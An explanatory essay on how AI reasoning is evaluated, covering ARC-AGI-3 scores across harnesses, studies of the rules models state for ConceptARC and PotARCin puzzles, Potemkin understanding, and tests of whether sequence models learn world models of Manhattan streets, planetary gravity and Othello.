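OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to show how much the choice of harness mattered near the top of the scale. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

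Astra scored higher on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that without private reasoning, the model did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept.

In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, which makes it harder to beat. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. It now thinks leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

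But the number of actions measures only part of efficiency. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one finished. Chollet's definition concerns how much experience a learner needs, so the cost doesn't undermine the result under that definition. The cost does mean, though, that Astra may have considered many more possibilities in its reasoning than a person would.

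Astra's notes, written in a shorthand it made up as it played, give some idea of what it was tracking. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for three changes, in order, to the mechanisms coloured 8 and 10. It recorded the controls as "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18)", which gives the cell to click for each operation. In another game, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the player's position, that it was carrying nothing, and its direction. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and compact.

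These notes separate the things in a game from the actions that change them, a distinction a player needs in order to plan. On the Standard harness, the notes were also Astra's main way to preserve a plan, so it plausibly relied on them. Proving this directly would require an experiment, such as changing a coordinate in a note and checking whether the next click moves.

ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, then checked the predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players couldn't write programs.

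Other laboratories soon caught up. The table shows the ARC-AGI-3 scores of leading models with each harness. GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 date from November 2026.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | not reported | 99.1% |
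| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness labels for Carbon's score and for Fable's higher one are inferences, because ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Fable's 81.2% was the highest Standard score when the foundation published its annual results on 4 December, so any higher score should come from the adapter.

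The harness also changes which model scores higher. Fable 5.2 is about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness and about two points behind with the adapter. This reversal is a problem for Hardt's defence of benchmarks, which relies on stable rankings.

### Similar scores on version 1, very different scores on version 3

Some models do very well on the older puzzles and badly on the games. These results all come from ARC Prize's list:

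| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |

The fall from 94.5% to 5.8% overstates the drop in performance because the scales differ. The older tests count correct answers, while ARC-AGI-3 squares a measure of efficiency, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* points out. A model that finished every level of every game in four times the baseline number of actions would score only 6%.

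Comparing two models on the same test avoids that problem. Sonnet and Inkling have the same score on version 1 and differ by about two points on version 2, but are 70 points apart on version 3. Some of that gap may come from the harness, which the list doesn't identify. Still, the older scores did not predict how the two would do on the newer test.

One possible reason is that the games require more than the puzzles do. A puzzle solver gets all the evidence at once, while a player in ARC-AGI-3 has to find it, remember it and choose a goal. If this is the reason, the high scores on version 1 were sound but measured only one component of efficient learning. Another possible reason is the heavy practice that ARC Prize suspects, which would have made the puzzles less novel than Chollet intended. Both explanations may be true, and it isn't possible to tell them apart from the scores.

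Further evidence suggests that puzzle scores can come from narrow abilities. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A year earlier, that would have been close to the best commercial model's score. Such a small network is unlikely to have much general intelligence, so a moderate score on these puzzles probably doesn't require it.

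In either case, a score above 90% on ARC-AGI-1 is evidence that a model can work out rules in puzzles of that type, but not that it can learn new skills efficiently in general, which is what the test was meant to measure.

The same doubt applies to version 3. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it in July 2026, a record at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes private puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved over its predecessor much less than it had on version 3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain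 in reasoning.

### Moved goalposts or a planned series

ARC Prize is easily accused of moving the goalposts, because it has introduced each new version while AI systems were improving quickly. The timing of its announcements is a fairly good defence. In December 2024, ARC Prize promised in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) to release a second version the following year, in the same format but harder for AI. The same post reported o3's success, so it doesn't prove that the plan came first, but the planned format and release date suggest that work was already under way.

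The record for version 3 is clearer. ARC Prize's preview page, *ARC-AGI-3*, dates the start of development to early 2025 and the launch to 2026. Three sample games came out in July 2025, when no system was close to beating ARC-AGI-2, so the designers can't have invented them in response to such a result. ARC Prize now promises in its testing policy to release a new version roughly every year, partly because the private tasks become less secure as more companies' systems are tested on them.

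ARC Prize has also kept Chollet's definition. It says the series aims to measure the remaining gap between current AI and a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". After Astra's result, ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI, and said it had made clear at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

The foundation's publicity was less careful about low scores. When it released the human data for ARC-AGI-3, the foundation wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Failure can be evidence against AGI even if success does not prove it, because a system with the full range of human skills should be able to play these games, while a system that can play them might lack other skills. But failure is evidence only if the test gives the system a fair chance, and OpenAI's experiment showed that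 the scores at the time partly measured forgetting caused by the harness.

A series with no final test could also go on forever, and no result would ever count as success. The rule that untrained people must be able to solve every task has prevented this so far. The designers would have to stop if they could no longer find anything that ordinary people could do and machines couldn't.

The next version may not follow that rule. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If most people can't solve them in a short session, a model's failure would no longer show that it falls short of ordinary human intelligence.

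## How models solve ARC puzzles: the rules they state and how they use them

As the puzzle about falling cells showed, an ARC score doesn't always show which rule a solver used. Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute have looked for this problem in real models by asking the models to state their rules and by checking whether the models could use one rule for several purposes.

### The ConceptARC puzzles

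Many ARC puzzles combine several ideas and are hard even for people, so a wrong answer reveals little. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) wrote simpler puzzles, ten for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count". Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 tasks. The puzzles for a concept differ a good deal. For sameness, the solver must keep only the matching shapes in one puzzle, keep only the lines that point the same way in another, and compare the two halves of a grid in a third. A shortcut might solve one of these but is unlikely to solve most of the group.

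Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, reported that GPT-4 solved 33% of the tasks and people 91%, with three tries each. They also tested GPT-4V, a version that reads images, on very simple puzzles, and scored only the grids it described. GPT-4V sometimes described the right grid after stating a wrong rule, and sometimes stated the right rule but got the grid wrong.

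### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

By 2025 the best models could match people on these puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave all 480 tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt at each task and had to return an output grid and a rule in plain English. The researchers presented the grids as numbers, the usual ARC format, and separately as images. In some runs the models could write and run Python code. The human answers came from the 2023 study, whose participants saw images and described their rule after each correct answer.

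The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule captures the designer's idea, an unintended rule fits every example but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the grid contains several coloured shapes, and the top and bottom ones disappear. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude's rule was much the same. Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two on the list. o3's rule removed the smallest shapes, but this did not fit all the examples.

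A made-up version of the puzzle shows how Gemini's rule could fit. Suppose that all the shapes are the same size, so only the colour numbers matter:

| Shapes from top to bottom | Remove top and bottom | Sort by number, remove first two |
|---|---|---|
| Example: green (3), cyan (8), yellow (4) | cyan remains | cyan remains |
| Test: cyan (8), green (3), yellow (4) | green remains | cyan remains |

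Both rules explain the example, but they give different answers on the test. The numbers are only labels for colours, so if cyan were 1 instead of 8, the picture would look the same, but sorting would no longer explain the example. In the real puzzle, Gemini's rule also fitted the examples, but its test grid was wrong.

A model can also produce the correct grid with an unintended rule, and a score based on grids alone would count this as a success. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the colour numbers that occurred least often and return the second smallest, which gave the right answer.

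Deciding whether a rule captures the designer's idea takes judgement. One member of the team classified each rule and another reviewed the classification. As a check, four members independently classified 192 rules, and pairs agreed on 84.8% of them on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is good enough to compare large groups of rules, though two raters would still disagree on roughly one rule in seven.

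### Grid scores that were too high or too low

When o3 was given the puzzles as numerical grids and had access to Python, it got 75.6% of the output grids right, compared with 73% for people on their first attempt. But o3 stated an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. Most of that difference came from unintended rules, which o3 stated for 21% of its correct grids and people stated for 3% of theirs.

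With images, o3 made the opposite error, stating the intended rule on 40.0% of tasks but producing the right grid on only 29.2%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put a shape slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues found visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

The table compares the two ways of scoring models with access to Python. The percentages for intended rules on numerical grids are calculated from the published breakdown.

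| Model | Numbers: right grid | Numbers: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

When the puzzles are given as numbers, o3 scores about 21 points higher than Claude on output grids, but the two state the intended rules about equally often. A little of Claude's deficit comes from formatting, such as commas between rows, and accepting those answers would have raised its grid score to 59.2%. Grid scores also exaggerate how much worse o3 does when the puzzles are given as images, since it loses 46 points on grids but only 17 on rules.

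### How fair the comparison with people is

People saw colours, so they couldn't have used the colour numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits, which nobody has tested. The image results are a partial check, because 30% of o3's correct grids there still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. But o3 got only 140 of those grids correct, and it could write code that turned the picture back into numbers.

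The human figure of 7% is also uncertain. The team could not classify 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids, mostly because they were unclear or missing. If all of those people had used a poor rule, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. This is unlikely, since a badly worded rule can still be a good one. If the unclassified rules resembled the rest, the figure would be about 9%. The 2023 study had also excluded 55 of its 482 participants for empty or nonsensical explanations, which may have made people's rules look better. People therefore probably find the intended rule more often than these models did, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

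Each model's way of solving a puzzle also varied between runs. When the team ran 48 tasks three times, a model's rule fell into the same class every time on only about 54% to 56% of them, although the overall proportion of rules in each class was stable. Across all the runs on numerical grids, at least one of the three models stated the intended rule for 454 of the 480 tasks, so together they could find nearly all of the intended rules, though not reliably.

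A stated rule might also differ from the process that produced the grid. The rules matched the models' own grids in more than 90% of cases, which is some evidence that the rules and the process were related. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell still calls such rules "only a first approximation" to the mechanism.

Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages do not describe current systems. Beger and colleagues ran a small test on a later model, GPT-5.2, in which they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". Its score fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from about 23% to 13–17% on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles were otherwise identical, so a solver that relied only on shapes and positions should have done equally well. The researchers conclude that the model had become too closely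 fitted to the numerical format. It may have used the order of the digits or simply had more practice at reading grids of digits, but the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether an unintended rule is a fault

Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that solving puzzles like these requires working out what the author had in mind. A few examples are always compatible with more than one rule, so a solver who finds a different rule from the author's hasn't obviously made a mistake. Beger and colleagues describe unintended rules as a mismatch with the abstractions that people use, rather than as incorrect.

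The rules can be judged by how well they worked on the test grids. The published breakdown implies that o3, given numerical grids and Python, got the right grid 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, 55% when it stated an unintended one and 35% when it stated an incorrect one. Unintended rules that fitted every example failed almost half the time on the test grid. But this comparison is partly circular, because the answer key follows the designer's rule. If another rule fits the examples but gives a different test grid, that grid is marked wrong.

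A fairer criterion is whether a rule still works after changes that shouldn't matter, which anyone can check without asking what the designer intended. Gemini's rule about colour numbers fails, because renumbering the colours would change its answer. Claude's rule for a puzzle about overlapping shapes has a similar weakness. It identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This worked on the examples and would have worked on all the test grids, but it would fail if the bottom shape were compact.

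Other unintended rules are more defensible. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini removed the magenta cells that touched empty space connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers treated this rule as a stand-in for the real concept, but it is close to a definition of being outside and should work for any shape with a closed outline. Although it might give a different answer from a person's if the outline had a small gap, it doesn't rely on a coincidence in the examples. Because some unintended rules express the intended idea in a less familiar way, o3's 21% probably overstates how many of its correct grids depended on a fragile shortcut.

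How much an unintended rule matters depends on what the score is meant to show. If the aim is to show that a model can find some rule that fits the examples, an unintended rule counts as a success. But Chollet also presented ARC as a test of something close to human intelligence, and for that purpose it matters that people and models generalise differently from the same examples. The difference also matters in practice, because a person who shows a model a few examples usually expects it to continue them as another person would.

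### Potemkin understanding

Stating a rule is only one sign of understanding it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* whether models that show one sign of understanding a concept also show the others. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real places.

Their argument begins with why exams work for people. An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions, but people misunderstand concepts in a small number of structured ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions are enough to expose it.

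In the formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks each relevant statement or example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that nobody with a human misunderstanding could answer entirely correctly. If a person's *f* agrees with *f*\* on the keystone set, it must agree everywhere. A model has Potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on the keystone set but not everywhere else. An exam designed for people is therefore a reliable test of a model if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's; otherwise, the model may pass without understanding the concept.

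GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but failed to write lines that followed it. It then recognised that its own words did not rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they misjudged about 28% of examples and failed about 40% of the time when asked to write or edit one. The paper reports the 28% as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

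The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't establish that a person understands a concept either. The post also points out that no people took the test. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but these examples don't replace a measured human error rate. The results show that a correct definition was a poor guide to what these models could do, but not how much better a guide it is for people.

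Another experiment checks whether each model agrees with itself, so it needs no human comparison. The model writes an intended example or non-example of a concept, then later judges whether it is an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini in about 1.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so in about 2% of cases, compared with 6.5% for its ordinary model V3. But R1 was no better than V3 overall at applying the concepts, so a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

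### PotARCin: five uses of one rule

In September 2026 Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied this idea to ARC. A puzzle's rule has no textbook definition for a model to memorise, and software can mark the answers. For each of the 400 public training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the researchers used one program that generates new examples of the rule and another that applies the rule to any grid. They then tested five uses of each rule. For the puzzle about falling cells, these would be:

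- Definition: write a Python program that makes the cells fall.
- Classification: look at five pairs of grids and decide which ones follow the rule. All five decisions must be right.
- Generation: invent a new pair of grids that follows the rule.
- Editing: repair a faulty pair, such as one with a cell left hanging in mid-air.
- Inversion: start from a final grid and supply an earlier grid that would lead to it.

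Some of these tests are easier than they sound. When the rule is that cells fall, a model could pass the inversion test by returning the final grid unchanged, since cells that have already landed stay where they are. Beger, Yi and Mitchell observed that models often chose the simplest valid answers on the generation and inversion tests. The definition test is much stricter, because the program has to work on about 300 grids.

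They also wrote P-ARC, a set of 50 new puzzles, because the models had probably trained on the public ones. The table shows how often each model produced the right grid in the ordinary test and how often it passed all five uses of a rule. The middle column is the product of the model's five separate pass rates, which is how often it would be expected to pass all five if success at each use were independent of the others.

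| Model | Public puzzles: right grid | Public: all five uses | Public: all five if unconnected | New puzzles: right grid | New: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31.0% | 6.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.0% |

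The three proprietary models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, solved 84% to 89% of the public puzzles in the ordinary way. But the five models succeeded at all five uses on only 21% to 58% of these puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of the new ones. The ranking of the models also changed, as Kimi had the lowest grid score on the public puzzles but did about as well as Claude on all five uses.

### How much of the fall comes from the scoring

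Requiring a pass on all five uses lowers any solver's score. A solver that passes each use 85% of the time would pass all five 44% of the time if the results were independent (0.85⁵ = 0.44). Gemini passed the individual uses on 76% to 88% of the public puzzles, close to its 89% on the ordinary test, so most of its drop from 89% to 58% comes from combining the uses. Every model scored higher than the prediction in the middle column, because a puzzle that is easy in one use tends to be easy in the others.

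Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested whether five different uses of a rule are more likely to expose a failure than five attempts at the same use. They chose 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. The five different uses exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while repeating a single use five times did so in 20.2%. The difference is statistically significant, but it nearly disappears without the generation test (15.0% against 14.4%). Much of what the five uses revealed in this sample was unreliability that repeating one test would also have revealed.

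Nobody has measured how well people do on the five uses. The researchers showed each new puzzle to a few members of their own team and kept it if at least one of them found the right grid. This shows that the ordinary version of each puzzle is solvable, but not how an untrained person would do on classification or inversion. On ConceptARC, people got 73% of grids right on their first attempt. A person who passed each of the five uses at that rate would pass all five on 21% of puzzles if the results were independent, about the same as MiniMax. People would probably do better because they would remember the rule from one use to the next.

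The models' ordinary grid scores were also much lower on the new puzzles, so these puzzles may be harder. The team estimates that they fall between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. Familiarity with the public puzzles could also explain some of the difference.

Most of the models also ran with low reasoning effort to save money. More effort might have raised their scores, since Claude's score for all five uses on the public puzzles fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when the researchers removed its allowance for thinking. Newer models might also do better.

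Some of the faulty pairs in the classification test contained wrong grids made by people. On the new puzzles, models accepted between 47% and 71% of these pairs as valid, a much higher share than for most computer-made errors. Some of the grids may contain careless slips that are hard to spot. Others may follow a different rule that also fits the examples, and accepting those would be reasonable. The researchers acknowledge that a pair marked as invalid may be valid under another rule.

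### Answers that contradict a correct program

Because the definition test has a model write its rule as a program, researchers can run the program and compare the result with the model's other answers. Beger, Yi and Mitchell looked at cases in which the program was correct but an answer in classification, generation or inversion was wrong. The program and the answer agreed in only 21.1% of these cases on the public puzzles and 17.1% on the new ones. They conclude that models frequently contradict a rule they have correctly written down.

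These percentages are less striking than they seem, because a correct program gives the right result and a wrong answer will usually disagree with it. The two can still agree, since the researchers counted a program as correct if it worked on the puzzle's own examples and test, and such a program may fail on other grids. In the generation test, they also rejected copies of the examples, even though a copy follows the rule.

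When a model had written a correct program, about 9% of its other answers were wrong on the public puzzles and about 24% on the new ones, according to the published counts. Models did worst at generation, with error rates of 16% and 40%, though some of those failures may be rejected copies. The percentages for the new puzzles are based on only 891 answers, almost half of them from Claude.

Even a genuine error may come from the model inferring a different rule, rather than failing to apply the one in its program. Each request started a new conversation, so the model couldn't see the program it had written and had to work out the rule again from the examples. The models in the ConceptARC study often arrived at a different rule when they repeated a task. An experiment could separate the two explanations by including the model's own correct program in each new request. If the errors persisted,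 the model would be failing to apply a rule it had been given, whereas if they disappeared, it would have had trouble finding the same rule again.

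## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: testing whether a model has a map or a law

An ARC puzzle can have more than one reasonable rule, so people can dispute whether a model has learned the right one. Keyon Vafa of Harvard University and colleagues avoid this problem by training models on data from systems that researchers fully understand, such as a street network or planets moving under gravity. They then test whether a model that predicts the next step has also learned the underlying map or law. Either would be a world model, a representation of the states a system can be in and how each action changes them.

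### Learning Manhattan from directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and turned each ride into a line of text. Each line gives the starting junction, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". They trained transformers to predict the next direction without showing them a map. The real network has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 stretches of street.

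One model trained on the shortest route for each ride, another on routes that were shortest after the researchers altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on routes that wandered at random. Each model's top choice was a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of junctions. A probe could also identify the taxi's current junction from the models' internal numbers at least 91% of the time.

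Legal turns are weaker evidence of a map than they seem. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, columns are hardly ever full, so a program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, would pass a test of legal moves on more than 99% of boards.

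### The same-state and different-state tests

A better test covers moves beyond the next one. In a simple example, two streets run east–west and two run north–south, crossing at four corners. A taxi starts at the north-west corner.

| Route so far | Taxi is now at | Legal next turns |
|---|---|---|
| east, south | south-east corner | north, west |
| south, east | south-east corner | north, west |
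| east | north-east corner | south, west |
| south | south-west corner | north, east |

The same-state test compares two routes that end in the same place. "East, south" and "south, east" both lead to the south-east corner, so a model with a map should allow the same continuations after either. If a model allows only north after one route and only west after the other, both turns are legal, but the model is treating one corner as two different places.

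The different-state test compares routes that end in different places. After "east", the taxi can continue south and then west, but after "south", the same moves would take it off the grid. A model that allowed "south, west" in both cases would fail to distinguish the two corners.

On this small grid, the next turn is enough to tell any two corners apart. In Manhattan, many junctions allow the same next turns, and only a longer sequence of turns can distinguish them. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole sequences, and counted a turn as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%. They also treated the destination as part of the state. The table's different-state column covers sequences that are valid after only one of two routes, and gives the share that the model allowed after the right route and rejected after the other.

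| Routes used in training | Top choice is legal | Same-state test | Different-state test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with imitated traffic | 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The low scores of the models trained on shortest routes are hard to interpret. Such a model may give a legal turn a low probability because shortest routes don't use that turn, even if it has the streets right. The model trained on random routes is a fairer test because its training data included all sorts of legal turns. It told different places apart almost perfectly but failed the same-state test half the time.

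That test is very strict, however. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route, and the model failed if it rejected any turn in them after the other route. If the continuations averaged 50 turns, a model that went wrong once in about 2,200 turns would fail half the time. When the researchers checked only the next turn, the model they tested scored 100%.

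### The reconstructed map and the detours

Rare slips could therefore explain the 50%, so it matters whether the errors were random. To check, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each model's routes implied. They asked for routes between 6,400 random pairs of junctions, and about 20% of the routes from the model trained on random wanderings contained an illegal turn. Their program used real streets wherever it could. When a route made an impossible turn, the program added a street, choosing the one that made most of the following turns possible.

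The resulting map contained streets labelled "north-west" that headed east, and others that could exist only as flyovers above the real ones. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and randomly changed a direction in the same share of them as the model had got wrong. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, which is good evidence that the model's errors were more than isolated slips. But the map shows what the model's routes imply, and nobody found those flyovers inside the network itself.

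The researchers then forced the models off their chosen routes. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. These are the shares of routes that were still valid:

| Routes used in training | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
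| Shortest, with imitated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data average nearly 40 turns, so if each turn had a 1% chance of being a detour, about a third of routes would include one. The share of valid routes fell by nearly a third, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. After detours, the models made turns that did not exist, so a preference for efficient driving can't explain the drop.

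The model trained on random routes still navigated well when the researchers replaced half of its turns. Vafa and colleagues note that it also did best on their two tests, so the tests ranked the models sensibly. It scored only 50% on the same-state test, but that was not a serious defect for this task. The model could navigate the city without a coherent map because its training routes had already passed through so many odd places.

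### From orbits to forces

Planets offer a harder version of the same question. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to many other things. For two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, the force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

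where G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The researchers used a test they call an inductive bias probe to find out what the model had learned besides orbits. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend a few examples in one way when several ways would fit. They fine-tuned the model on a few examples from a new task that depends on the supposed law, then looked at how it filled in the rest. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extend the examples according to those laws.

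In one experiment the new task was to give the force on each planet in our own solar system, and the model saw the true force at 1% of the points. Its answers for the other points were poor. The researchers then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. Here are three of them next to Newton's law:

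| Source | The force is proportional to | Effect of doubling the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | m₁m₂/r² | falls to a quarter |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | none |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | may rise, fall or change sign |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | none |

The output of the formula for Galaxy 2 can't vary by a factor of two, whatever the masses. Under Newton's law, moving a planet from the smallest typical distance in the simulations to the largest would weaken the force by a factor of nearly 20,000.

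A formula search returns a nonsense formula when no simple law fits, so the cosines of cosines don't describe what the network was calculating. The formulas are evidence that the model's answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the inconsistency between samples suggests that the answers did not follow any other single law either.

The task might have been unfair, because a planet's mass cancels out of its equation of motion around a much heavier star. The orbit therefore doesn't reveal the mass, and the model couldn't have worked out the force from the orbit alone. To address this, the researchers included two true force values from each test system in the training data. The masses stay constant within a system, so the model only had to account for distance. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula search still gave the wrong law, m₁/eʳ.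 The search itself worked, since a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five galaxies.

### Kepler's law instead of Newton's

In a reply from Stanford University, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to how the data was presented to the model. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network began training with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the trained model and found that it had only partly learned this, which made it unlikely to discover a law that depends on distance.

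They trained new transformers on plain coordinates, adding a little noise so that small errors would not build up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, a probe could read the size and shape of the ellipse from the network almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probe read the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force.

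The reason lies in the equation of motion. If a short time Δt separates the positions, the next one is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt².

A network that can work out the acceleration, which depends on the force, needs only two positions for this calculation. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse well, but a network that sees 100 can fit the curve and continue it. Liu and colleagues found that this gave better long-range predictions.

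So a transformer that fails to learn Newton's law may have learned Kepler's, which is also true and works better for the task it was trained on. This weakens any general conclusion that such networks learn only meaningless tricks. Vafa's narrower result still holds, since we shouldn't expect a model that has learned only ellipses to do well on forces. The reply also used easier data, in which every star had the same mass. Its probes found information about the force in the network but did not test whether the network could use it for a new task.

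### The board inside an Othello model

The best evidence that a sequence model can learn more than sequences comes from the board game Othello. Players place discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the current position.

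Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, only on lists of Othello moves. It learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, and a probe could read the positions of the discs from its internal numbers. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stores the state of each square in a simple form, as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move.

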